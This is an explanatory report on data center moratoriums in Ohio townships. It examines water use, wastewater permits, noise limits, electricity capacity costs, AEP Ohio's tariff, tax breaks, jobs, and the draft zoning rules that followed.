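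The standard measure of water use is liters per kilowatt-hour of electricity that the servers use. *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) multiplies the two to estimate a site's cooling water:

**Daily water = IT energy in kWh × liters per kWh**

IT energy means the electricity for the computing equipment alone, without the cooling. Han and colleagues give 2024 rates for 12 large operators, ranging from 0.06 to 1.36 liters per kilowatt-hour. For 100 MW of servers running constantly:

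- 100,000 kilowatts × 24 hours = 2.4 million kWh a day.
- At the low rate, 2.4 million × 0.06 = 144,000 liters, or about 38,000 gallons a day.
- At the high rate, 2.4 million × 1.36 = 3.26 million liters, or about 862,000 gallons a day.

These figures include only the water that the data center consumes, mostly by evaporation. The amount it takes from the supply is about a third higher, because operators typically return a quarter of it as wastewater.

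The results are also annual averages, and cooling towers use the most water in hot weather. Han and colleagues found that a data center's busiest day often uses six times as much water as its average day, and sometimes more than ten times. They estimate that 100 MW of servers with evaporative cooling generally needs a peak supply of 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day.

Columbus's water utility serves 1.4 million people, so even a data center using 2.5 million gallons a day would use less than two gallons for each of them. The same data center could be too much for a smaller utility. In a 2006 federal survey, water systems serving 10,001 to 50,000 people could treat an average of only 0.84 million gallons more than they needed on their busiest day. Han and colleagues think the situation is similar or worse now, because utilities usually expand only as their population grows.

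Lordstown, the village in the Ohio Supreme Court case, has the opposite problem because it built its water system for car and steel factories that have since closed. Guy Coviello, who leads the regional chamber of commerce, told WYSU that a large new customer could help stabilize water rates there.

### What Ohio's data centers use

| Site | Water use | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Google, New Albany | 405 million gallons in 2024, about 1.1 million a day | Company figure |
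| Google, Lancaster | 207 million gallons in 2024, about 570,000 a day | Company figure |
| Google, Columbus | 177 million gallons in 2024, about 480,000 a day | Company figure, as the site was coming online |
| Amazon, Jerome Township | About 350,000 gallons on its worst day | Estimate for one data center |
| Undisclosed company, Lima | "Millions of gallons daily" | Agreement with the city |

The Google figures come from Columbus Free Press' *Google's Columbus data center secrets exposed*, and the other two come from the public radio station WYSO (2025). The three Google sites together averaged about 2.2 million gallons a day. Intel's planned chip factory near New Albany would need at least 6 million gallons a day, according to CBS News, so data centers are not the only large new water users in central Ohio.

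The Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2026), an advocacy group, estimates that data centers accounted for 0.6% of Ohio's water consumption in 2025. Even if that is right, a town whose treatment plant is nearly full may struggle to serve a data center, because it can't necessarily draw on spare water from other systems in the state.

A township may also have to decide before anyone knows how much water a project needs. In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) was still designing the cooling for its Ohio data centers. According to the Ohio House's *More Than Electricity*, the company has pledged to use "zero water for cooling", while Google plans to replenish more water than its data centers use by 2030. Microsoft's pledge would help a local water system more, because replenishing a river elsewhere does not add capacity to a town's treatment plant.

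Columbus is studying whether data centers could use recycled water. Axios' *Columbus explores recycling water for data centers* (2026) reports that the idea is at a very early stage and would need new regulations, millions of dollars and the companies' cooperation.

### Lake Erie and inland wells

How much water a town can spare also depends on where the water comes from. A utility on Lake Erie can run short of treatment or pipe capacity long before it runs short of water. A utility with wells is also limited by how quickly rain refills the aquifer, the underground layer that holds the water, and it may share that aquifer with farms and homes. Han and colleagues note that, nationally, systems that use surface water have more spare capacity than those that use groundwater.

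Water supply can be a concern even near a Great Lake. Helena Volzer of the Alliance for the Great Lakes, an environmental group, told WYSU that homeowners, farmers and developers in southwest Michigan already have conflicts over groundwater. The largest AI data centers can use up to 5 million gallons of water a day, WYSU reported.

Few data centers drill their own wells. Most buy treated water from a utility, but that utility may pump groundwater, as Columbus does for part of its supply. A data center without its own well could therefore still affect a nearby homeowner's well. Planners have reason to study this risk, but there is no documented case of an Ohio data center drying up a household well.

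### Where the wastewater goes

Evaporation leaves minerals behind in a cooling tower, so operators regularly drain and replace some of the water. The drained water, called blowdown, is warm and salty. It can also contain biocides, chemicals that stop algae and bacteria from growing, according to Ohio EPA slides from the Dayton area's planning commission, MVRPC (2026).

Most Ohio data centers send their wastewater to a city treatment plant. Only one has a permit to discharge directly into a river or lake, the Alliance for the Great Lakes said in Wastewater Digest's *Ohio EPA drops proposed streamlined wastewater permits for data centers*. In New Albany, data centers need an industrial permit to connect to the sewers, and Columbus treats their wastewater. Some data centers there purify their cooling water and return it cleaner than they received it, according to the City of New Albany's *Resident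 Questions*.

The dispute in 2026 was about direct discharge. In January Ohio EPA proposed a general permit, a single set of conditions that data centers across the state could use instead of applying for individual permits. It would have covered blowdown, other cooling water and stormwater (Wastewater Digest, *Ohio EPA proposes first general NPDES permit for data center wastewater discharges*, 2026). The Ohio Environmental Council (2026) and other groups argued that the permit would be unlawful.

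The Ohio EPA received more than 7,000 comments and dropped the proposal on July 21, according to Farm and Dairy's *Ohio EPA scraps rule to permit data center discharge into waterways*. A data center that wants to discharge into a river must still apply individually, and the public can comment on each application. Smith (2026) reported in *Ohio EPA to review data center wastewater permit for river disposal* that the data center must also follow Ohio's antidegradation rule, which protects fish, wildlife and drinking water sources.

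Volzer welcomed the decision but pointed out that an individual permit could still allow direct discharge. Her main concern was heat, because warm water encourages harmful algal blooms in Lake Erie and the Ohio River. Farm and Dairy also raised the possibility of PFAS, long-lasting industrial chemicals, but gave no measurements from an Ohio data center. With only one direct discharge permit in the state, the fear of polluted rivers mostly concerns data centers not yet built.

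### Where the noise comes from

Most of the constant noise comes from fans in cooling towers, chillers and dry coolers. The pitch of a fan's hum in hertz, or vibrations per second, equals the number of blades times the revolutions per minute, divided by 60. A fan with six blades turning 1,180 times a minute produces a low hum of 118 hertz. Transformers hum at about 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the power grid.

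Backup generators are louder but normally run only during tests and power failures. At a Microsoft data center near Sydney, Australia, consultants measured enclosed generators at 75 to 77 decibels from one meter away, and 52 to 58 decibels at 20 to 60 meters. Gas turbines that supply a data center's everyday power, by contrast, run day and night.

Besides the noise limit, Vienna Township trustee Phil Pegg early on wanted data centers using more than 5 MW to generate the excess on their own site or next to it, The Vindicator reported. The rule might protect the grid, but it could bring a gas plant, with its own constant noise, into the township.

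### Why a hum can pass a noise limit

Most noise limits use A-weighted decibels, written dB(A), which give less weight to low-pitched sound because people's ears are less sensitive to it. At 125 hertz, close to the pitch of the fan and the transformers, the reduction is about 16 dB. A 60 dB hum at that pitch therefore measures about 44 dB(A) and meets a limit of 45 dB(A).

Low-pitched sound is also hard to block. Air absorbs little of it, it bends around barriers, and it passes through walls more easily than high-pitched sound does. *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers* (Bray and Dominici, 2026) recommends keeping dB(A), because most health research uses it, and adding C-weighted decibels, or dB(C), and a frequency analysis that can pick out a single tone. The dB(C) scale reduces low-pitched sound much less than dB(A) does. A German standard treats the dB(A) reading as inadequate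 by itself when the dB(C) reading is about 20 decibels higher.

### Vienna Township's 85 dB limit

In February 2026 Pegg proposed a limit of 85 dB at the property line. To see what that would mean for a neighbor, suppose that a data center's fans are 100 feet inside the line and produce exactly 85 dB there. Sound from a small source falls by about 6 dB each time the distance doubles:

| Distance from the fans | Sound level |
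|---|---|
| 100 feet (the property line) | 85 dB |
| 200 feet | 79 dB |
| 400 feet | 73 dB |
| 800 feet | 67 dB |
| 1,600 feet | 61 dB |
| 3,200 feet | 55 dB |
| 10,000 feet | 45 dB |

The level would not fall to 45 dB until 10,000 feet away, almost two miles. In practice, the ground, trees and buildings would absorb or block some of the sound. But a long row of fans is not a small source, so close to it the sound falls more slowly than in the table.

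Some governments set a night limit of 45 dB. Rush County (2026), in Indiana, allows 60 dB(A) at the property line by day and 45 at night. A limit of 85 dB is 40 dB higher than that night limit, so it allows 10,000 times as much sound energy. Most people would hear 85 dB as roughly 16 times as loud as 45 dB.

Few data centers, if any, would be loud enough to reach Vienna's noise limit at the property line. Every reading Bray and Dominici list is below 85 dB(A), including the one taken a meter from a running generator, so the limit would have done almost nothing to protect neighbors.

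By August the township had drafted full zoning rules for data centers, and trustee Kim Ellis wanted noise limits of 45 dB in the evening and 50 dB during the day. Pegg replied that the draft's limits, which officials did not specify, were the lowest a judge would allow, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *Vienna extends data center moratorium* (2026).

A draft in Greenfield Township (2026) would allow 70 dB at the property line but require data centers to be 1,000 feet from any line next to a home. The setback would probably protect homes from noise more than the limit would, since a small source would have to produce about 96 dB at 50 feet to reach 70 dB at 1,000. New Albany has no decibel limit. According to the city's *New Albany Data Center Zoning Information Sheet* (2026), it compares industrial noise with average street traffic in the nearest residential district and prohibits sound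 that is objectionable because it is intermittent or shrill.

### What people have measured near data centers

Bray and Dominici searched journals, government records, lawsuits and news reports through July 2026 for noise levels at named data centers. They found figures for six sites, none in Ohio, ranging from 39 to above 70 dB(A). No figure came from a peer-reviewed study with calibrated instruments, and several came from residents' own meters. The readings were taken at different distances and by different methods, so averaging them would be meaningless.

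In Loudoun County, Virginia, a county supervisor saw readings of 51 to 53 dB(A) at the property line of a home near a Vantage data center that runs on gas turbines. The readings were within the limit of 55, yet residents reported a hum and vibration. In November the county was working on new noise rules after recognizing that its zoning does not deal well with some low-frequency sound, according to All Virginia News' *Loudoun County Reviews Zoning Updates for Data Center Noise Management* (2026).

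Neighbors of an Amazon data center in Prince William County, Virginia, measured about 58 to 65 dB(A) before the company replaced its fans. Afterward they measured about 48 to 55 dB(A), a large improvement, but the C-weighted average was still 60 to 63 dB(C) and low tones remained. The replacement cost about $30 million, according to a community estimate, which suggests that it is better to settle the fan design before construction.

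A computer simulation, *FDTD Model of Noise Pollution from an AI Data Center* (2026), predicted that low-frequency noise from a site in Beaver County could be significant near the data center and where the land rises sharply on either side of a river. Distance alone may therefore be a poor guide to noise levels in hilly country. Measurements at the site would be needed to confirm the prediction.

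In Ohio, the best-known complaints are about the "industrial buzz" from Amazon's data centers in Jerome Township. Trustee Wezlynn Davis has said the noise might comply with the rules. A-weighted sound measurements discount low frequencies, which could explain how a low hum complies and still bothers residents. Without a published frequency analysis from the site, though, this explanation is only plausible.

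Amazon's work to reduce the noise there may help, as it did in Virginia. Operators can also fairly object to residents' readings when nobody has calibrated the meters, as Atlas Power did in North Dakota. But companies rarely publish their own measurements, and Microsoft produced its Sydney survey because its development permit required one.

No peer-reviewed study has examined the health of people living near data centers. Research on low-frequency noise in general consistently links it to annoyance, with weaker evidence for disturbed sleep. Quiet data centers rarely attract complaints or measurements, so the published record can't show how common noise problems are.

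### Do data centers heat the neighborhood?

Heat was among the concerns behind Painesville Township's moratorium. Nearly all the electricity a data center uses ends up as heat, so a 100 MW data center on 100 acres would release about 250 watts per square meter of land, day and night. That is roughly a quarter of the power of bright midday sun. But warm air rises and wind spreads it, so this figure does not show how much warmer a neighbor's yard would be. There are no known temperature measurements around an Ohio data center.

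Some of the heat could be useful. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) cites an analysis of a Swiss university campus in which data centers could supply up to 40% of district heating. That requires nearby buildings that need heat, and a data center surrounded by farmland has few.

### What zoning can and cannot prevent

| Concern | What township zoning could do | What it cannot control |
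|---|---|---|
| Fan and transformer noise | Require setbacks, quieter equipment, limits in dB(A) and dB(C), and measurements after opening | Data centers across the village line |
| Backup generators | Limit testing hours and require enclosures | Emergency use during a power failure |
| On-site power plants | Regulate smaller plants, unless they qualify as public utilities | Plants of 50 MW or more with a state certificate |
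| Water supply | Require a public water connection and proof of enough capacity | How much other users take from the same river or aquifer |
| Wastewater | Require a sewer connection | Ohio EPA's discharge permits |
| Heat | Require setbacks and possibly temperature limits | Warming from data centers outside the township |

Two Indiana counties offer examples of detailed rules. Rush County allows generator tests only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., with 48 hours' notice to adjacent owners. Franklin County's *Data Center Community Fact Sheet v2.0* (2026) describes anti-vibration mounts for rotating machinery and an average limit of 5°F on how much a data center may warm the air at its property line. Ohio townships may have narrower powers than Indiana counties, so a township's lawyer would need to check whether chapter 519 supports each rule.

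Zoning can do more about noise than about the other harms, because noise depends largely on distance and equipment, and a township can review both before construction. Noise is much harder to fix later because new zoning generally does not apply to a data center that is already operating lawfully. Better rules in Jerome Township may therefore do little for the people who already hear the buzz.

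## Who pays for the electricity, and what does a community gain or lose?

Customers across a 13-state grid share much of the cost of supplying data centers, so a township moratorium does not protect residents from higher electricity prices. A community with a moratorium can lose tax revenue and construction work, but only if a developer would otherwise have built there. How much it loses also depends on the tax breaks the developer would have received.

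### How a large load raises other customers' bills

Ohio is part of PJM Interconnection, a grid that covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. A new data center on the grid can raise other customers' bills through transmission and capacity costs.

Power reaches an area through high-voltage lines and substations, known as transmission. When a data center needs more power than the existing lines can carry, the utility builds new ones and recovers the cost from its customers over decades. Other customers may be no worse off if the data center pays for everything the utility built to serve it, but if the project shrinks or never opens, they could be left with the cost of equipment nobody needs, called a stranded cost.

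The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state office that represents residential customers, complained to federal regulators in 2023 about the oversight of local transmission projects. The local projects that the state's utilities, including AEP and FirstEnergy, have planned since that complaint add up to over $4.3 billion (Howland, 2026, *Ohio ratepayer advocate urges FERC to resolve 3-year-old local transmission complaint*). That total is not limited to projects for data centers.

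Capacity is a commitment by a power plant to be available when demand is highest. PJM buys these commitments at auction, normally three years ahead, and electricity suppliers pass the cost on to their customers. PJM uses a demand forecast to decide how much to buy, so a data center can raise the price before it is built.

| Delivery year, starting in June | Price per megawatt per day | Total | Estimated data center share |
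|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | No estimate |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

The prices and totals come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The estimates in the last column come from Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor. Each total is the capacity multiplied by the daily price and the number of days in the year, so for the latest auction it is 138,318 MW × $325 × 365 days = $16.4 billion. Customers may pay more or less, because some suppliers own power plants or have contracts at other prices.

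The last three auctions had a price cap. Without it, the latest price would have been nearly $555 and the total $29.7 billion, according to Utility Dive. At the capped price, PJM bought about 6,800 MW less than its reliability target, and only 525 MW of what it bought was new. The shortfall leaves PJM with smaller reserves and more risk, though it does not necessarily mean blackouts.

To see what these prices mean for a household, suppose that a home draws 2.5 kilowatts, or 0.0025 MW, when demand on the grid peaks:

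- At $28.92, its share of the capacity cost is 0.0025 × 28.92 × 365, or about $26 a year.
- At $325, its share is 0.0025 × 325 × 365, or about $297 a year.

The difference is about $270 a year, or $23 a month. An actual bill would differ because of PJM's adjustments for reserves and the terms of the supplier's contract.

Data centers are only one reason Ohioans pay more for electricity. According to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Energy* (2026), electric bills in the state have risen 62% in a decade, and customers paid more than $683 million in subsidies for aging coal plants.

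### How much of the increase comes from data centers?

Monitoring Analytics compares each auction's cost with what it would have been without data centers in the demand forecast. By that method, data centers account for 38% of the cost of the latest auction and 46%, or $29.4 billion, of the cost of the last four, Utility Dive reported. If the 38% applies to the household above, data centers cost it about $9 a month.

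Most of that cost came from planned data centers. Utility Dive reports that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in the December 2025 auction was for data centers that might open by the delivery year. Over three auctions, planned data centers added $21.3 billion and operating ones added $1.8 billion.

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, whose members use a lot of electricity, argues that utilities have inflated their forecasts. Its *Watchdog* (2026) exaggerates the problem, though, in a headline that attributes $47 billion to unbuilt data centers. That is roughly the entire cost of the three auctions.

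Good evidence suggests that some of the expected demand was speculative. After AEP Ohio, a utility that serves much of the state, including Columbus, required financial commitments from developers, requests for new data center power fell from 30,000 MW to about 5,700 MW, according to WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court*. Demand from all of the company's Ohio customers has recently peaked at 8,000 to 10,500 MW. Even the remaining 5,700 MW would raise that peak by more than half if developers built everything.

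The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) attributes higher prices to both growing demand and weak investment in supply, which it traces to uncertainty about data centers and PJM's rules. Julia Hoos of Aurora Energy Research told Utility Dive that new plants need significantly more than the $325 cap to be financially viable. If new plants had opened as quickly as demand grew, the same data centers would have raised prices much less. The monitor's estimate measures how much data centers added to the cost under the conditions that existed, but it doesn't establish who was at fault.

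Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, wants data centers either to contract for their own generation or to buy capacity in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts. Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers. Bowring said they could not keep that pledge under PJM's current rules.

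### Why a moratorium does not lower the electric bill

In the latest auction, the price was $325 everywhere in PJM, including its separate zones for the Cleveland, Dayton and Cincinnati areas, so a township with no data centers gets no discount. Southern Maryland News Net's *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs Across Maryland* (2026) reports that utility customers across PJM will ultimately pay the capacity costs, although the effect on a bill varies by state, utility and customer.

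One moratorium is also too small to affect the price. A 100 MW data center equals about 0.07% of the capacity PJM bought. If its developer moves it to another part of the grid, total demand stays the same. Even canceling it would not have lowered the price in the latest auction, because without the cap that price would have been far above $325.

Many moratoriums together might affect electricity prices. Morningstar DBRS, a credit rating agency, warned in July that growing opposition could make data center projects riskier to finance, Utility Dive reported. If that led developers to cancel projects totaling thousands of megawatts, PJM would need less capacity. But there is no known estimate of how Ohio's moratoriums have affected prices, and the latest auction has already set the capacity price through May 2029.

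A moratorium could delay a transmission line that only a local project needs. The savings from the delay would be spread across the utility's customers, so township residents would receive only a small part.

### AEP Ohio's data center tariff

AEP Ohio, an electric utility, had its own moratorium on connecting new data centers. In May 2024, it applied for a data center tariff, a published set of prices and conditions for those customers. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio, the state regulator, approved the tariff in July 2025 and ordered the company to lift the moratorium (PUCO, 2025). It approved the tariff because of the risk that other customers would have to pay for underused transmission lines.

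The tariff applies to data centers with a load of 25 MW or more. Each must pay for at least 85% of the demand it has committed to, under a 12-year contract, and pay a penalty if it leaves early. Suppose that a data center signs a contract for 100 MW but uses only 40 MW:

- The minimum is 85% of 100 MW, so AEP Ohio bills it for 85 MW.
- It pays for 45 MW that it does not use.
- If the demand charge were $10,000 per megawatt a month, a round number chosen for this example, the bill would be $850,000 instead of $400,000.

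A data center that used 95 MW would pay for 95 MW, because its use would exceed the minimum. In the 40 MW case, the data center doesn't pay for the last 15 MW it reserved, so other customers are strongly but not completely protected.

The minimum helps pay for the utility's equipment. Ohio customers can buy the electricity itself from a competing supplier, and those who don't choose one get the utility's default service. If a large data center suddenly returned to default service, it could raise the default price for households. In August 2026 the commission addressed that risk by requiring data centers to give 180 days' notice before they return (PUCO, 2026). AEP Ohio will then buy their power separately and charge them the whole cost.

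Neither rule changes PJM's capacity price. The tariff also covers only AEP Ohio's territory, while FirstEnergy's utilities serve most of Northeast Ohio, where Painesville Township is.

Five data center companies have separately provided $8.4 million to help people pay utility bills. AEP estimates that each $1 million can help about 2,600 people, so the fund would reach about 21,000, with roughly $385 each, according to Shillcock (2026), in *Few Ohioans facing higher electric bills will benefit*. This helps the recipients but is tiny compared with the capacity costs.

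### The appeal to the Ohio Supreme Court

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association appealed the tariff to the Ohio Supreme Court on November 3, 2025, according to its *OMA Asks Ohio Supreme Court to Overturn PUCO's Discriminatory Rate Plan Decision* (2025). It argues that a utility should set prices by how customers use electricity, not by their industry, and fears that factories could otherwise be singled out next.

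The manufacturers, along with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others, had supported a different settlement. It would have covered customers above 50 MW in any industry, but only if AEP could prove that the load would strain the transmission system, Hall reported. An expert witness for the manufacturers testified that AEP's tariff could create several billion dollars in new costs for customers, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025). The article adds that AEP told investors the contractual minimums were increasing its revenue. But the tariff was meant to raise data centers' payments, so this alone does not show that other customers will pay more.

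The Buckeye Institute, a free-market research group, also opposes the tariff. In its *Data Center Tariff Undermines Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), economic research analyst Aswin Prabhakar predicts a long-term loss for Ohio. The institute expects companies to build in other states instead, according to The Center Square's *Power company's data center tariffs before Ohio Supreme Court* (2026).

AEP replied that the commitments would prevent stranded investments, Mahoning Matters reported. The Consumers' Counsel, Maureen Willis, defended the tariff in a brief on March 24, 2026, arguing that "cost causers should pay their fair share." Scioto Post's *Battle at the Supreme Court* (2026) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among those appealing, but Hall names only the manufacturers' energy group as appealing to the Supreme Court. The three companies had joined the manufacturers in an earlier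 challenge that the commission rejected, according to News 5 Cleveland.

The court had not ruled by October 19, 2026, and the manufacturers' energy updates through November 20 report no decision. The manufacturers have warned that House Bill 646, a pending data center bill, could write the tariff's approach into state law.

### The case against moratoriums

In May 2026, days after Painesville Township's vote, the Greater Cleveland Partnership, a chamber of commerce with more than 12,000 members, urged communities to judge each data center proposal on its merits. Its president, Baiju Shah, told News 5 Cleveland that moratoriums signal "we're not open for business." The chamber expects developers to invest in other parts of Ohio and the Great Lakes region instead.

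The chamber also argues that communities with moratoriums lose influence, because a data center in the next town may use the same water system and grid, and residents would feel some of its effects without a say in its design. A day later, the Cleveland Building & Construction Trades Council similarly warned that communities that block data centers would "forfeit revenue, jobs and influence" while still depending on them for digital services. Both groups have an interest in more construction, and data center work is keeping tens of thousands of laborers busy across Ohio.

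In its principles, the chamber calls for data center operators to pay the full cost of their power, including grid connections and transmission upgrades, and to prevent noise problems for neighbors. The chamber did not ask communities to accept every project, and it wants any incentives they offer tied to performance, so that a community can recover the money if a company breaks its commitments.

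The argument about influence is right about electricity, since a moratorium does not affect regional prices, but it is weaker for land use. A township whose zoning does not mention data centers already has little influence over a project, and a pause gives it time to write rules on noise and setbacks. The argument applies better to a permanent ban, or to a moratorium that trustees keep extending without writing rules.

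### Did any projects move?

There is no documented case of a developer leaving an Ohio township because of a moratorium and building in a neighboring one. In the best-known cases, developers stayed, at least in the short term. Lordstown's developer spent almost a year suing for a review of its plan, and Crane presented its proposal to Pierce Township while a moratorium was in force. In Ashville, EdgeConneX kept pursuing its project until the village council exempted it from the moratorium in April 2026, Hall reported.

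Bitdeer's annexation petition in Weathersfield Township is the closest thing to a move, but it would keep the project on the same land under a different government. The company started the petition before the township adopted its moratorium, so the moratorium cannot have caused it.

Requests to AEP Ohio fell steeply, possibly in part because developers left the state, as the Buckeye Institute predicted. But some developers may have had no financing or asked about several sites for one project, and the total does not show where any of them went.

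This evidence can't rule out that projects moved. A developer who drops a township before contacting anyone leaves no public record, and most of the moratoriums are less than a year old. Still, the chamber's claim about lost investment is for now a prediction.

### The sales tax break

Ohio offers data centers a sales tax break on equipment and construction materials. A September 2025 study for the Ohio Chamber of Commerce Research Foundation found that the state attracted more than $40 billion in data center investment between 2017 and 2024. In 2024, data centers received $554.9 million in state sales tax breaks and $166.8 million in local ones, News 5 Cleveland reported, for a total of $721.7 million.

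An investment figure is a poor measure of what a community gains, because a large part of the money buys computer equipment made elsewhere. Tax revenue is a better one, and WYSU reported two estimates, both from the industry's side:

| Commissioned by | Year | State and local taxes | Direct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Coalition | 2023 | $931 million | Not reported by WYSU |
| Ohio Chamber of Commerce Research Foundation | 2024 | More than $1 billion | $260 million, or about a quarter |

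Direct revenue comes from the data centers themselves. Indirect revenue includes taxes paid by suppliers and by workers when they spend their wages. It is harder to credit to data centers because some of those suppliers and construction workers would have found other work.

In 2024 Ohio's tax breaks were almost three times the direct revenue from data centers. Whether the state lost money, and how much, depends on how many data centers would have come without the breaks. If a company would otherwise have gone to another state, Ohio gave up no tax it could have collected.

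If the industry contributes $1 billion in taxes after receiving $721.7 million in breaks, the breaks pay for themselves only if less than 58% of the industry would have come without them (1,000 ÷ 1,721.7). The threshold falls to about 26% if only the $260 million in direct revenue is counted. This calculation leaves out the cost of public services and higher electricity prices, both of which make the breaks harder to justify.

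Ohio economists mostly oppose the subsidies. In a survey by the research firm Scioto Analysis, only one, Ejindu Ume of Miami University, agreed that they were a good idea, according to Mahoning Matters. Albert Sumell of Youngstown State University wrote that data centers bring "very few permanent jobs and high external costs." But eight of the 14 economists thought the costs of a statewide ban would outweigh its benefits, according to The Times Leader's *Ohio economists believe taxpayer subsidized data centers a bad idea* (2026). That question was about a permanent ban on large data centers, so the result is weak evidence about a six-month pause.

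Innovation Ohio, a progressive policy group, wants the state to end tax breaks for data centers and make developers build their own power supply, according to Evans in *Report urges Ohio lawmakers to nix data center tax breaks*. Governor Mike DeWine paused the 100% sales tax break in May 2026, according to Ellen Essman of Ohio State University Extension. The pause affects the state and counties more than townships, which do not collect sales tax.

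### How property-tax abatements affect townships and schools

Property tax is the main local revenue a township can expect from a data center. The county, fire district and school district may also tax the building, and schools usually receive a large share. Perry Village estimates that schools would get $155 million (48%) of the $326 million from its proposed campus.

An abatement exempts part of a new building's value for a set number of years. Suppose that a building would normally owe $1 million a year, and the developer gets the 75% abatement for 15 years that Perry Village proposed:

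- For the first 15 years, the owner pays $250,000 a year on the building.
- The local governments and schools forgo $750,000 a year, or $11.25 million in total.
- From year 16, the owner pays the full tax, though by then the building may have lost value.

If the developer would not have come without the abatement, the schools and the township still collect more than they did from an empty field. But most of the revenue arrives late, while costs such as fire protection begin on the first day. Township trustees may not control the decision to grant abatements; in Jerome Township, county officials approved them.

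Ohio no longer taxes most business equipment as property, so a data center owes property tax on its land and buildings but not on the servers inside, which can be worth more. Loudoun County, Virginia, does tax computer equipment, so its large data center revenues are a poor guide to what an Ohio township would collect. A school district may gain less than it collects in new taxes, because its state aid can fall as its taxable property grows.

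Pete Sepp, president of the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, argues in the group's *New report shows Ohio data center development leads the way* that data centers can reduce everyone else's property taxes. This can happen with a levy that raises a fixed sum, such as one that repays a school construction bond. The owner of a valuable new building pays part of the sum, so other owners pay less. A tax abatement delays most of that benefit.

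### What 120 permanent jobs mean for a $3.6 billion project

The Lordstown developer had promised 1,600 construction jobs and 120 permanent ones, according to Litowitz, in *AI developer's zoning suit to move ahead*. The proposal covered 1.65 million square feet of buildings on 133 acres:

- $3.6 billion ÷ 120 is $30 million of investment for each permanent job.
- 1,600 ÷ 120 is about 13 construction jobs for each permanent one.
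- 120 ÷ 133 is 0.9 permanent jobs per acre, close to the estimate for Perry Village.

Construction could provide more work than these ratios suggest. If each of the 1,600 jobs lasted two years, together they would provide 3,200 years of work, which the permanent staff would take almost 27 years to match. This helps explain why the building trades are among the strongest supporters of data centers. But construction workers may commute from other counties, and they leave when the project is finished.

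The statewide job estimates also depend on work outside the data centers. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce credits the industry with supporting 95,217 jobs in 2024, a figure that other groups dispute, according to the Columbus Free Press. That averages 476 jobs for each of about 200 data centers, four times the number of permanent jobs the $3.6 billion Lordstown project would have created. Most of the total must therefore come from construction, suppliers and workers' spending.

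A village such as Lordstown can tax the wages of people who work there, but an Ohio township generally can't unless it shares a joint economic development district with a city or village. For most townships, a data center's permanent jobs would help the residents who got them but add little to the township's budget.

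## What did townships do with the time?

Few places finished their rules before their first moratorium ran out. By early December 2026, the most common outcome was an extension. Some governments moved toward case-by-case approval, and Pierce Township's trustees asked for a permanent ban. Liberty Township, in Butler County, changed its zoning without adopting a moratorium.

### How the early moratoriums ended

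| Place | First moratorium | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Jerome Township | September 2025, 9 months | Draft rules, with no known final vote |
| Washington Township, near Dublin | December 2025, 90 days | Extended to September 5, 2026 |
| South Bloomfield (village) | December 2025, 180 days | New zoning code that leaves out data centers |
| Ashville (village) | December 2025, 180 days | Council exempted the EdgeConneX project in April 2026 |
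| Lordstown (village) | January 2026, 180 days | Extended 180 days from July 5 |
| Maumee (city) | February 2026, 12 months | Repealed by about the end of April |
| Pierce Township | February 2026, 8 months | Extended twice; trustees requested a ban in November |
| Vienna Township | February 2026, 180 days | Extended to October 16 |
| Shalersville Township | Start and length unclear | Extended six months in April 2026 |
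| Weathersfield Township | Spring 2026, 6 months | Extended six months in September |
| Howland Township | June 2026, 180 days | Extended in November |

Seven of these 11 governments extended their moratoriums, but that probably overstates how often townships need more time. All the extended moratoriums except Shalersville's were originally set for eight months or less. Most of the townships that chose a full year in the spring of 2026 have not yet had to decide whether to extend their moratoriums.

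Townships extended their moratoriums at different stages of drafting rules. Vienna's rules were a few steps from adoption when the trustees added 60 days as a precaution, the Tribune Chronicle reported in August. It is unclear whether the rules took effect before October 16. Weathersfield was further behind, with its zoning commission, law director and zoning inspector still working on the rules in September, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *Data center rules not yet ready* (2026).

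In Shalersville, where Bitdeer plans 15 buildings, the trustees approved their extension in early April, according to Maczko's *Data center ban* (2026). Lordstown also had a developer waiting, but only one person commented at the public hearing on its extension, according to The Vindicator's *Lordstown extends data center moratorium* (2026).

No moratorium is confirmed to have expired with nothing to replace it. But a moratorium can lapse without a vote, and reporters are less likely to cover a meeting where nothing happened. Moratoriums in the cities of Norton and Waterville were due to end by early June, and it is unclear what followed them.

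### Jerome Township's draft rules

Jerome Township's trustees started a broad revision of their zoning resolution. The best account of it is the LUC Regional Planning Commission's *Staff Report* (2025), a review by planners who serve Logan, Union and Champaign counties. The year is probably a typo for 2026. The report gives a meeting date of January 8, which was a Wednesday in 2025 but a Thursday in 2026, and the commission's April meeting was also on a Thursday.

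The draft would make data processing a conditional use in two zoning districts, as trustee Wezlynn Davis had wanted. It did not clearly do the same in a third, the Innovation Planned Development district, and the planners recommended that it should. Otherwise, a developer might look for land there to avoid the stricter review.

The draft also required earth mounds and other screening. The planners wanted the township to specify the slope of the mounds so they would look more natural. They also wanted screening beside land zoned for homes, even if nobody had built there yet. But they questioned the minimum height for walls and fences, because a tall fence can't hide a very large building.

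Two other clauses went beyond the design of data centers:

- The township could deny an application if water and sewer service was not available. The planners questioned whether that decision belonged to the township or to the utility, and advised asking a lawyer.
- Any project other than one- and two-family housing would have to join a joint economic development district, which can tax wages, before it could get a zoning permit. The planners recommended rejecting this clause, as they had in 2023, because it did not serve the purposes for which state law allows township zoning.

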